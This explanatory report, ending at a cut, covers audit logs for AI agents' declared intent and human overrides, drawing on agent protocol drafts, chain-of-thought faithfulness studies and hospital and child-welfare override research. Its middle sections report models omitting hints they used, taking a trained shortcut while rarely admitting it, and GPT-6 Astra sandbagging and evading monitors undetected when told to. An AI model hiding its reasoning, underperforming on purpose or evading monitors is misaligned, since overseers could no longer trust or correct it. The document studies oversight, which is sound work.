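The `type` of reasoning takes one of six standard values. The agent may be following a rule, following an instruction, drawing its own inference, gathering information to reduce uncertainty, moving a longer mission to its next stage, or retrying after a refusal or failure. A retry must refer to the earlier attempt and explain what has changed. The `hem_urgency` field gives the agent's view of whether a person should decide. If the agent enters `REQUIRED`, the action waits for a person even when the rules would allow it.

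The agent sends the declaration to what Sato calls the governing enforcement component, software that stands between the agent and the systems it can affect. The component then works through these steps:

1. It checks the declaration, and rejects it if a required field is missing, the identifier has appeared before, or the details don't match the agent's permission.
2. It signs the declaration and adds it to an append-only log.
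3. It tests the request against the owner's rules, which may take the declared confidence and type of reasoning into account.
4. If the rules allow the action and no human decision is pending, it lets the action run and logs the result. Otherwise it logs the refusal or the wait and informs the agent.
5. After an action has run, it compares that action with the declared one and logs whether they match.

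This order fixes the agent's stated reason before anyone knows the outcome. The agent can't wait until the manager complains and then submit a better explanation as the original. Sato claims that this makes it structurally impossible to fabricate intent afterwards in a system that follows the draft. The agent could still give a false reason at the start, as he accepts in a passage headed "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof."

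How well the log resists interference from the agent depends on which of three levels a company installs. At the lowest level, the component may be a code library inside the agent's own program. At the middle level, it runs as a separate process with a signing key the agent can't reach, and at the highest, it runs in protected hardware. The draft also allows a "thin" declaration for agents with limited reasoning ability, which may omit the goal, the reasoning and the confidence score. Without these, the declaration still records the requested action in advance but doesn't explain it.

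The comparison in step 5 checks only whether two action names are exactly the same text. It doesn't compare the amount or the stated goal with the result. In the example both names are `shop:order:refund`, so the component records a match whether the shop pays out $40, $46 or $4,600. The draft also requires the agent to declare the same action that it submits for approval, so a mismatch would mostly reveal a fault in the software between approval and action.

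### Why the confidence score is hard to use

The agent assigns its own `confidence_level`, and the component cannot verify the score when it arrives. Sato proposes looking for patterns over at least ten declarations. If an agent often claims a confidence of 0.80 or more and the component often refuses its requests or refers them to a person, the log should carry a warning. The default threshold is 40%.

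The published formula doesn't quite measure overconfidence, because it divides all refusals and referrals by the number of high-confidence declarations. Suppose an agent makes five confident requests, all of which the component allows, and five hesitant ones, of which it refuses three. The ratio is three to five, or 60%, so the agent would get a warning for overconfidence even though every confident request succeeded. Counting only the refusals of confident requests would fix this.

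A more serious problem is that permission doesn't show that an action was right. If the rules allow refunds on order 1182, the component will approve a $46 refund whether or not it is right, and the agent's score of 0.92 will look justified. Sharma and Shah (2026) warn about such false precision in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed architecture for agent software. They point out that a score of 0.87 may come from a calibrated model, a rule of thumb or a provider's own claim. They want each score to include its supporting evidence and the identity of whoever produced it.

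### The user's request and the agent's plan

Published formats use the word "intent" for two different things. In Sato's draft it is what the agent declares it is doing. In other formats it is what a person asked for:

| Record | Whose intent | Main contents | Connection to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| `intent_spec` in Chernov's Brain API | The user's | Goal, dataset, deadline, cost limit | A separate decision record holds the identifiers of both the request and the plan |
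| `IntentEnvelope` in Sharma and Shah's Agent Operating System | The user's | Request in the user's words, limits, criteria for success | A separate `ExecutionDirective` holds the identifiers of both |
| Intent declaration in Sato's draft | The agent's | Next action, goal, reasoning, confidence | The declaration is itself a statement of the next step |

Sharma and Shah's sample request is "Summarize the incident and recommend next actions", with a limit of $2 and a ban on side effects. It does not specify how an agent will do the job. In the previous version of the draft, from 10 June, Sato distinguishes his declaration from another proposal, in which a person signs a set of limits before the agent starts work. Those limits go from the person to the agent, whereas his declaration goes from the agent to the enforcing component at every step.

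The lamp refund shows why a record should hold both the manager's request and the agent's declaration. Suppose the shop pays out $46. A reader with only the declaration would find nothing wrong, because the agent announced a full refund and made one. With only the request, the reader would see that the shop had overpaid by $6, but not how. With both, the reader can see that the agent's plan had already dropped the second half of the instruction.

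Suppose the agent had declared a refund of $40 for the lamp, but the shop had still paid out $46. The request and the outcome would be the same as before. But the error would have arisen after the declaration, perhaps in the tool that calculates refunds, so the shop would need to repair different software.

Version 05 of the draft partly connects the two kinds of intent. Before a session begins, the component can convert a person's prompt into a structured expected outcome. The record keeps up to 2,000 characters of the original prompt and may list warnings about anything ambiguous or out of scope. If the component had to narrow the request, the person must acknowledge the change before work starts. Later declarations can refer to a signed endorsement of that outcome. Sato makes this reference compulsory for one class of agent, and the draft seems inconsistent about a second.

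Keeping the original words matters because the structured version can easily lose a detail. An expected outcome of "order refunded" would fit a refund of either $40 or $46, and the delivery charge appears only in the prompt.

### The case for leaving reasons out

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that also puts a checkpoint between the agent and the outside world, but deliberately removes the prompt, the model's written reasoning and natural-language justifications before making a decision. It keeps who is acting, the system and object affected, the operation, its parameters, the possible scale of damage and the surrounding conditions.

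The system then rewrites the action in a standard form. An agent might write "Deploy the payments service to production" in plain English, or send a JSON request that uses the word `deploy` or `release`. All of them become the same record, with the same hash. The system bases its decision on that record (A), the current policy (P) and the relevant state of the system (S):

decision = Eval(A, P, S)

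The system permits, defers or denies each action, and the same action, policy and state must always produce the same decision. Human approval changes the state, and the system then evaluates the action again. The log entry for each decision contains a sequence number, the hash of the action, the policy version, a hash of the state, the decision, the time and the hash of the previous entry. An auditor who can retrieve the original action, policy and state can recompute the decision without rerunning the language model.

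Fatmi tested a prototype on one computer. In the consistency test, 10,000 runs produced a single hash, and the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. The evidence that agents can't bypass the checkpoint is mixed. He reports that several kinds of attempted bypass all failed, but his coverage figure for normal operation is 0.9993. By his definition, that means about seven actions per 10,000 attempts ran without valid authorisation. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced. Someone also has to decide which words mean the same thing across a company's tools, and a speed test doesn't measure how well they do it.

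The best argument for this design is that an agent shouldn't be able to influence its own permission by how it describes an action. A language model may word the same plan differently each time, and a compromised one may choose its words to get approval. To prevent this, Sato forbids systems to grant extra privileges on declared confidence alone. However, his draft also requires a refusal message to identify which fields in the declaration the agent could have changed to get approval. If an agent then returns with a confidence of 0.80 instead of 0.70, an auditor can't tell whether it found better evidence or just changed the number.

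Fatmi's argument from determinism is weaker. Once a declaration is logged, its confidence score is as fixed as the refund amount, so a rule that refuses refunds below a confidence of 0.75 would always give the same answer for that score. The agent might not choose 0.92 again if it were rerun, but the rule would use the logged score. The stronger objection to using that score is that the agent isn't a trustworthy source for it.

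Sato's best argument is that some questions can't be answered from the action alone. In the lamp case, Faramesh would record that a particular policy version permitted a $46 refund on order 1182. That record would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone find the misunderstanding. He also points out that agents with different purposes can make identical requests. An agent that opens a patient's file to book a scan makes the same request as one that opens it to build a marketing list, but a hospital would want to allow only the first.

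A company could combine the two designs by logging the agent's reasons alongside the hash of the action but keeping those reasons out of its authorisation rules. Investigators could still read the reasons, and the agent couldn't use clever wording to get an action authorised. The company would have to give up rules based on declared purpose, such as the one the hospital wants, but that is probably a small loss as long as nobody can verify the purpose an agent declares.

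### Testing whether stated reasons are true

Researchers have mostly studied this question through the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its final answer. They call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Because they can't read the cause directly from the model, they introduce one themselves.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version of the test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is a randomly chosen option that the model did not pick the first time. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

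Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied this kind of test with six types of hint, including a user's suggestion, a visual pattern marking the correct options and a message implying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

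In a second experiment, Anthropic trained a model on tasks with a planted shortcut to a high score. The model learned to take the shortcut in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six sets of tasks it mentioned the shortcut less than 2% of the time. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the figures are of historical interest.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) provides newer figures for 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available. It examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer, and looks separately at the model's working and at the final answer that a user sees:

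| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the working | 55.4% |
| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In both (the remainder) | 32.3% |

The working acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases, and the final answer did in about 33%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to intent reports, because a `reasoning_basis`, like a final answer, is a short statement for somebody else to read. The study didn't test intent reports, though. Results also varied widely, and for some combinations of model and hint, the working acknowledged the hint and the answer left it out in more than 90% of cases. A company would therefore need to test the model it uses.

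The 88% and Anthropic's 25% come from studies that used different models and different sets of hints, so the difference between them does not show that models have become more honest.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticises the hint test on the grounds that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short explanation has to leave something out, and an incomplete account isn't necessarily false. The paper's experiments used small models, with roughly three to eight billion parameters, on fairly simple question sets. The objection is also a weaker defence of intent reports than it might seem, because a reader who needed to know about the missing influence still doesn't learn of it, even if the omission was innocent.

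*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier method in which researchers cut short Claude models' reasoning, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If breaking the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the reasoning probably wasn't producing the answer. The paper also describes a distinction between faithfulness and monitorability, which is how well an overseer can use the text to detect a problem. A model's reasoning may appear faithful and still omit the factor that an overseer needed to see.

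### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports it across most lengths of output.

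The news site Forkast reports that controllability, a measure of the model's control over its chain of thought, rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. These figures are second-hand but fit OpenAI's description. The increase is bad for oversight, because the chain of thought is less useful as evidence when the model can easily shape it.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes went unnoticed during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning in ordinary-looking text. It stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do under pressure, not how often it does so in normal use.

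OpenAI reports that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may be better behaved, but OpenAI's internal monitoring covers the chain of thought as well as the model's actions, so some of the fall in flags could come from reasoning that is harder to monitor.

The company concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. The same applies to intent reports, perhaps more strongly, because an agent writes them specifically for the record.

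### A driving model that explains its path

A driving model offers a more direct test, because researchers can measure the planned movement that comes with its stated reason. NVIDIA's 2025 paper on Alpamayo-R1 describes a model that writes a short explanation with each path it plans for the car. It might write that it is slowing because a pedestrian is about to cross.

To measure agreement, NVIDIA's researchers converted each path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left. They then extracted the intended manoeuvre from the written explanation and compared the two using fixed rules. An explanation scored 1 if it agreed with the path on both speed and steering, and 0 if it disagreed on either or the program couldn't parse it. They also used this score as a reward in training, and reported that training improved agreement by 37%. A larger AI model separately graded the explanations'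 quality, which improved by 45%.

This is a better check than comparing two action names, because the path contains measurable detail that can contradict the explanation. But the researchers trained the model on the same kind of score they used to measure its improvement, so the 37% mainly shows that the training did what they intended.

The score also tests only what the car plans to do, not why. In Tempe, Uber's system planned to slow down for a right turn. If it had written "slowing for the pedestrian", its explanation would have matched its path, and it would have scored 1 with a false reason. The larger model's grade might not have exposed the error either, because there was a pedestrian ahead and slowing for her would have been sensible.

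### What an intent report is evidence of

An intent report is evidence that an agent committed to a particular action, for a stated purpose, at a known time. People can compare that commitment with what the agent then did. The report doesn't prove that the stated purpose caused the action.

A mismatch between an agent's stated intent and its recorded action is more informative than a match. If the agent declares a refund of $40 and the bank records $46, something has gone wrong, whether or not the agent gave its real reasons. If both records show $40, the agent paid what it declared, but it may have chosen that amount for a reason it didn't state.

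The comparison works only if the report is specific enough to turn out wrong. "Refund $40 to the original card and keep the $6 delivery charge" could conflict with the actual amount, destination or remaining balance, while "Help the customer with order 1182" is compatible with any refund. Sato's format has no standard field for an amount, so a shop that adopted it would do well to define one in the optional `metadata` field. The shop should take the actual amount from the payment provider's records, not from the agent. If the manager corrects the plan before approving it, the shop should log the correction as a separate entry, or the record will attribute it to the agent.

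Finding the cause requires an experiment. An engineer could rerun the agent several times on the original request and several times without the words "but not the delivery charge", then compare the plans. If the agent plans a full refund equally often in both cases, those words had no effect on the amount, even if its declaration cites the manager's instruction as the reason.

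## Override logs in hospitals, child welfare and agent workflows

If the shop manager changes the agent's refund from $46 to $40 before it goes out, she has overridden the agent. The shop could use a year of such corrections to find out what its agent keeps getting wrong, but only if somebody can interpret them. The total number of overrides is often a poor measure of how bad the software is.

Uber's operators could record a reason for taking over from the car, but hospitals have far more experience with such records. Researchers have checked doctors' overrides of medication alerts against patients' charts for more than twenty years.

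### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software compares the order with the patient's record and a database of drug information. If it finds a problem, such as an allergy or a drug interaction, it displays an alert. The doctor can then cancel the order or override the alert. The software logs the response and often prompts the doctor for a reason.

Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts, starting in 2009, at a teaching hospital with 793 beds. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers also judged whether overrides were appropriate, using set criteria, and concluded that about 60% were. The figure depended heavily on the type of alert:

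| Reason for the alert | Share of overrides the researchers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Patient already has the same or a similar drug | 98% |
| Patient has a recorded allergy | 96.5% |
| Hospital prefers a different drug | 82.5% |
| A different drug would suit the patient's age | 26.4% |
| A different drug would suit the patient's kidney function | 2.2% |

The first and last rows show two problems that need opposite remedies and that the overall rate doesn't reveal. Clinicians were nearly always right to dismiss the duplicate-drug warnings, so the hospital should have fixed or removed those warnings. They were nearly always wrong to dismiss the kidney-function warnings, so the hospital needed to find out why clinicians were ignoring good advice.

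AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, notes that the study covered only one hospital, which used an older ordering system built in-house, and that alerts of this kind have yet to improve clinical outcomes. An override counted as "appropriate" if a reviewer agreed with it, which does not show that the patient was unharmed.

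Other studies of kidney alerts reached very different results. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode 78.2% of the alerts. The researchers judged only 29.4% of 289 overrides appropriate, so the doctors seem to have been a large part of the problem. The study also compared doctors who overrode often with those who seldom did. This comparison is useful because if doctors respond very differently to similar alerts for similar patients, the alerts alone can't explain the difference.

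Clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode every kidney alert in a study covering 2017 and 2018, including 37,100 that advised a change of dose, according to the trade news site EHRIntelligence. The researchers judged only 12.5% of the dose alerts appropriate and 90.5% of the overrides justified, which suggests that the 100% override rate was mostly due to poor alerts rather than negligence.

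The remaining 9.5% of overrides were mistakes. If the percentage holds for all 37,100 dose alerts, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 3,500 of them. A likely explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see seven useless warnings for every useful one stop reading them. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, telling doctors to pay more attention won't help much unless the hospital also removes the useless alerts.

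*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. A hospital can therefore infer very little from a 90% override rate alone about whether its doctors were right to override the alerts.

### Lists of reasons

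*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) compared the lists of override reasons that ten US healthcare organisations gave their clinicians. Each organisation counted its drug interaction alerts for 2016, the overrides and how often clinicians chose each reason. Clinicians overrode 91% of the 3.1 million alerts.

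The ten sites' lists of override reasons had little in common. One site offered 100 reasons, while two offered only three each. The researchers sorted all 177 reasons into 12 categories, none of which appeared at every site. Two sites required clinicians to give a reason for every override. At the other eight, clinicians gave one for 8% to 82% of overrides, depending on the site.

Three categories of reason account for 78% of the two million overrides with a coded reason: the clinician will monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction isn't clinically significant, or the benefit outweighs the risk. Wright and colleagues report the 78% as a share of all overrides, but the three categories make up 56% of the full 2.8 million. One site supplied two thirds of the coded reasons, because it had by far the most alerts and made a reason compulsory. The ranking of reasons therefore partly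 reflects that site's list of 16 options. The high override rate doesn't depend on that site, since the other nine together had a rate of 90%.

Some of the recorded reasons are certainly wrong. Half of the 177 options had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant" or a statement that the patient doesn't have the allergy in the record. This was often because a hospital used one list for every kind of medication alert. Clinicians still chose these irrelevant options 84,911 times, or for about 4% of coded overrides. Nobody can count the clinicians who picked a plausible reason at random, because their entries look the same as those of clinicians who answered honestly.

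Earlier studies had found that when a system requires a typed reason, people often enter a space or random characters to get past the screen. Wright and colleagues didn't collect typed reasons, because their previous work suggested that these often contained confidential patient information and sometimes passwords.

It is unclear whether entries in the most common category should count as overrides. For example, some antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, so a patient who takes both may bleed. A doctor may reasonably prescribe both and test the patient's blood more often. If she clicks past the alert and selects "will monitor", the log records an override, even though she has accepted the warning and plans to act on it.

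Some systems didn't let clinicians stop a patient's existing drug from the alert window. A clinician who agreed with the alert had to override it, choose a reason such as "Order this agent, will stop other drug", and then remember to stop the other drug. In about 45% of overrides with a coded reason, clinicians promised to monitor the patient, adjusted the dose or agreed with the alert.

A Saudi hospital had a similar pattern in 2020. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors there overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. Their two most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient "as recommended" (33%) or adjust the dose "as recommended" (27.1%). So by the doctors' own account, about 60% of the overrides followed the system's advice.

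Doctors who chose "will monitor" did not necessarily follow through. At nearly all of Wright and colleagues' sites, choosing it only logged the choice. Only one site let clinicians order the precaution from the alert, and only for a few interactions. As with an AI agent's intent report, a hospital has to compare the entry with later events. For example, it could join the override log to laboratory records and count how many of the promised blood tests the doctors ordered.

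In another 52,886 cases, clinicians chose a reason that placed responsibility elsewhere, such as "Defer to pharmacist". The ordering system did not necessarily notify the pharmacist. Wright and colleagues recommend requiring the clinician to name the responsible person, who would then have to review and approve the order. They also recommend short lists of reasons specific to each pair of drugs.

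The researchers couldn't test how much the screen layout affected clinicians' choices because hospitals don't consistently record changes to their software's interface. They didn't know how many reasons a clinician could see without scrolling. If clinicians often chose the top reason on a list, the researchers couldn't tell whether they chose it because it was true or because it was at the top.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

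A fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows how important it can be to record what was on the screen. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline take calls about possible abuse or neglect and either "screen in" a call, which sends a social worker to visit the family, or screen it out.

In August 2016, Allegheny County gave its child welfare call screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses county records, including earlier welfare cases and criminal history, to estimate the probability that the county will place each child outside the home and the probability that somebody will call about the child again. It converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the call. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, it labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a worker can still screen out the call with a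 supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some of the tool's live database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so the tool could score a family with a history of welfare cases as if it had none. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether workers followed wrong scores. They recalculated the score each call should have had and compared it with the one the worker saw. They excluded calls without a displayed score, calls the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls.

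Calls with the same displayed score had quite different screen-in rates depending on whether the score was right, so workers were not simply following the display. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the rest. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, the screen-in rate was about the same at every displayed score, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

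The workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Screening rates differed clearly only in the top range, where workers screened in 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had the label by mistake. Some of the resulting social worker visits to families with a false label may have been justified for other reasons.

The workers screened in about 45% of calls both before and after the tool's launch, but they changed which calls they chose, so they weren't just ignoring it. For calls that met the mandatory threshold on the recalculated score, the screen-in rate rose from 58% to 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers caught many of the errors because they had heard the call and could look up the family's correct history. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, so it isn't clear that people who start with the tool would do as well.

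The outcomes of the visits support the hotline workers' judgement. Among screened-in calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. But social workers don't visit a family when hotline workers screen out a call, so these figures can't show how many at-risk children the hotline workers missed.

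The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard, because it shows what the model would have produced from correct records, and those records change. For example, the county may identify a different adult as the perpetrator after the call. If the worker heard this on the phone and acted on it before anyone entered it in the database, the recalculated score would include it, and she would appear to have caught a software error when she only had the information earlier. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to matter less than the false zeros, which seems right, but they couldn't remove them entirely.

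### Keeping what the person saw

The Allegheny comparison needs two scores for every call. Three invented calls show what goes wrong with only one:

| Displayed score | Recalculated score | Worker's decision | Conclusion from the recalculated score alone | Conclusion from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9 | Screen out | Worker followed the tool | Worker departed from a wrong score |
| 8 | 19 | Screen in | Worker followed the tool | Worker departed from a wrong score |
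| 19 | 9 | Screen in | Worker departed from the tool | Worker followed a wrong score |

A researcher who had only the recalculated scores would be wrong about all three workers when judging who had followed the tool. She could judge this correctly from the displayed scores alone, but would not know that the tool was wrong.

Storing the displayed score as well as the inputs and the model version takes more space, but it preserves evidence that recomputing the score may not recover. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the fault afterwards, so they knew the wrong scores displayed after the tool's launch only because the county had kept them. They could not work out what wrong scores the tool would have displayed for calls before the launch.

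The log should therefore store the displayed value itself, and any label or warning beside it, when the person decides. It should also store the inputs at that moment, so that a later recalculation doesn't use facts nobody had yet. Wright and colleagues' difficulty with scrolling suggests also recording the screen version and the options it offered.

The warehouse robot's override log at the start of this report does not meet this standard because it records the robot's choice but not what the control desk was displaying when the operator pressed stop. The display might have been two seconds behind.

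### The override record in CHAP

A person either accepts or rejects a medication alert or risk score, but when an AI agent drafts a letter or contract, a reviewer can change anything from one word to the whole decision. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a record meant to distinguish wording changes from changed decisions.

CHAP is a format for the messages that people and agents exchange when they share work. A program called the Coordinator checks each message and adds the accepted ones to an append-only log. A reviewer may approve an agent's draft, reject it, decline to decide, pass it to somebody else, or override it. In CHAP, an override means the reviewer approves a changed version, so a rejection doesn't count as one. Override rates from CHAP are therefore not comparable with those from hospitals.

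Suppose the shop's agent drafts a $46 refund and the manager corrects it. The record below uses the field names from CHAP's own sample, with invented values and a shortened hash:

```json
{
  "id": "override-19",
  "task_id": "refund-1182",
  "reviewer": "human:manager@example.org",
  "based_on_artefact": {
    "kind": "draft",
    "content_hash": "sha256:3ce1..."
  },
  "logical_id": "order-1182-refund",
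  "intent_preserved": false,
  "diff": [
    {"op": "replace", "path": "/amount_usd", "value": 40}
  ],
  "result": {
    "amount_usd": 40,
    "message": "We have refunded your lamp."
  },
  "rationale": "The delivery charge was not part of the request",
  "tags": ["amount-changed"],
  "policy_refs": ["refunds.v4"],
  "ts": "2026-10-05T10:05:40Z"
}
```

The `based_on_artefact` field identifies the draft that the manager changed. The `diff` lists the changes in JSON Patch, a standard format for edits to JSON data. Each change has an operation, the place in the document and the new value. The `result` is the version she approved, and the `rationale` gives her reason in her own words. The `tags` let a program group similar overrides. The `logical_id` stays the same through every revision, so a reader can tell that the draft and the correction concern the same refund.

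The record doesn't contain the $46 figure. The `diff` and the `result` give only the new amount, and the original draft appears only as a hash, from which nobody can recover the text. Shahid and colleagues write that the record should preserve a snapshot of the draft, but their main sample keeps only this hash. The draft should exist elsewhere in the system, and a reader can use the hash to check that a file is the right draft. If the shop has deleted the file, the record shows that the manager set the refund to $40 but not what she changed it from.

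One reason to keep drafts outside the log is that they may contain personal data, which a company may have to delete, and an append-only log isn't designed for deletion. Shahid and colleagues recommend storing sensitive content separately, but acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the conflict with the right to erasure. A company could reduce the problem by copying only the changed values into the override record. Some of CHAP's other samples do this, with a `from` value next to the new one.

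Even a complete draft would not fully meet the standard that the Allegheny case suggests, because the hash covers only what the agent produced. If the review screen cut off the line with the amount, the manager approved or changed a draft she hadn't fully seen, and the record wouldn't show that.

The `intent_preserved` field most distinguishes CHAP from an ordinary edit history. The reviewer sets it to `true` if she kept the agent's decision and improved how the agent expressed it, and to `false` if she replaced the decision. Here the manager changed how much the customer gets, so the value is `false`. If she had only made the message friendlier, it would be `true`. The field is optional, and the software doesn't check it.

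The line between an edit that preserves intent and a replacement is not always clear. In CHAP's main sample, a reviewer warms up the tone of a reply to an unhappy customer and adds that she has requested a goodwill credit for the customer's account. The sample sets `intent_preserved` to `true`, but many managers would say that offering a credit is a new decision. A company that wants to count these flags needs a written rule, for example that any change to an amount, a recipient or a promise is a replacement. For a field such as `amount_usd`, software could apply the rule without asking the reviewer.

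CHAP is a draft by three authors at Brightbeam AI, the company behind the project, who describe version 0.2 as suitable for experiments and early pilots. Their TypeScript and Python implementations pass the same set of tests, which is evidence that two programs can handle the same messages, but doesn't show that the records help anybody supervise an agent. Shahid and colleagues report no field evaluation, and list pilots and comparative studies as future work. The paper's twelve scenarios are illustrations, even those with numbers, such as one in which a developer finds that 22 of 31 false alarms from a code-review bot have the same cause.

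### Thirty overrides in a hundred reviews

Suppose the shop's staff review 100 of the agent's drafts and respond as follows:

| Response | Number of drafts |
|---|---|
| Approve the draft unchanged | 70 |
| Override it, but keep the decision | 24 |
| Override it and replace the decision | 6 |

The override rate is 30%, meaning that staff have to change something in 30% of replies before they can go out. The shop can use this figure to plan staff time. Staff disagree with the agent's decisions 6% of the time, so a manager who reads "30% overridden" as "wrong 30% of the time" overestimates the disagreement by a factor of five.

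The two figures also suggest different fixes. Shahid and colleagues argue that many refining overrides mean the agent reaches the right decision but expresses it badly, perhaps because of a poor template. Many replacements point to bad decisions, perhaps because the policy is ambiguous or the agent lacks information about the case.

Suppose the shop then rewrites the template, and in the next 100 reviews staff make 12 overrides, 6 of which replace the decision. The override rate has fallen from 30% to 12% and the staff have less to do, but the agent's decisions are no better than before. Anyone who tracked only the total would think the decisions had improved.

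The replacement rate is easier to get wrong than the override rate. If 4 of the 24 overrides marked as refinements were really replacements, the true replacement rate would be 10% instead of 6%, while the override rate would still be 30%. With only 6 replacements in 100 reviews, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 12%, so a change from 6 to 8 the following month would be weak evidence of a real increase.

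The override rate also depends on how the shop chose the 100 drafts. An example policy in the CHAP paper sends a draft to full review if the task is critical or the agent's confidence is below 0.70, spot-checks other drafts below 0.85, and skips or samples the rest. Under such a policy, reviewers would mostly see the difficult cases, and the 30% would not apply to the agent's work as a whole. If the shop later raised the threshold for review, the override rate could change even if the agent did not.

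### Wrong decisions that nobody changed

All these figures come from cases where a person acted. An override log alone leaves out the agent errors that reviewers let pass, which are the ones that reach the customer.

Suppose an experienced manager goes back over all 100 of the first set of refunds and decides which of the agent's original decisions were right:

| | Agent was right | Agent was wrong | Total |
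|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer replaced the decision | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Reviewer kept the decision | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The agent made ten wrong decisions, and the reviewers caught five of them. They also replaced one correct decision. Another shop could have an identical override log, with the same six replacements, even if its other 94 decisions were all correct. In that shop, the agent would have made only five mistakes, and the reviewers would have caught them all.

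Unlike a log of overrides alone, CHAP also records approvals, so the shop has a list of the 94 decisions that stood and can check some of them. But an approval doesn't show that anyone read the draft, and Shahid and colleagues list approval without reading among the problems that CHAP doesn't defend against. They also warn against treating overrides as correct answers, since reviewers may be rushed, biased or inconsistent.

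Medical researchers have used patients' charts to compare what happens when doctors override drug alerts and when they follow them. *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003) covers 3,481 alerts at five practices, where doctors overrode 91.2% of allergy alerts and 89.4% of the most serious interaction alerts. The researchers looked for harm from drugs in 122 cases where the doctor prescribed the drug despite the alert and 67 where the doctor didn't.

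*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a similar review of 200 alerts that doctors overrode and 182 that they accepted, from 2019 and 2020. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share would probably be higher for alerts in general. Even if doctors accepted all 28 relevant alerts, the other 154 they accepted (about 85% of the 182) were not relevant, and an override log would contain none of them.

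Some errors produce no alert at all. In the same hospital data, 374,133 medication orders produced 39,286 alerts, so roughly nine in ten orders went through without one. If the software should have warned about some of those orders, the records of overridden and accepted alerts wouldn't show it. De-Arteaga and colleagues call it an omission error when a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. To find such errors, someone has to review cases the system didn't flag.

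Checking every decision again would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so a shop would check a random sample of the decisions that stood. The sample has to be fairly large, because if five of 94 decisions were wrong, a random sample of 20 would miss all five about 29% of the time. The reviewer should also decide each case before seeing the agent's answer, because reading a plausible draft first may incline them to agree with it.

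CHAP's "shadow" mode could provide this comparison before an agent goes live. It records the agent's output without delivering it, while people handle the cases themselves. If they can't see the agent's answers, every case gets an independent human decision, including those where a reviewer might have missed a mistake by the agent. The human decisions will contain errors too, so somebody still has to judge the disagreements.

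After that stage, the paper's sample rule for giving an agent more freedom requires, among other things, an override rate below a set maximum, no critical incidents and sign-off by a person. The override limit could reward careless review, because reviewers who approved every draft without reading it would bring the rate down to zero. A limit on the errors found in a blind sample would be harder to meet by accident.

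## The EU AI Act's logging duty and the formats proposed to meet it

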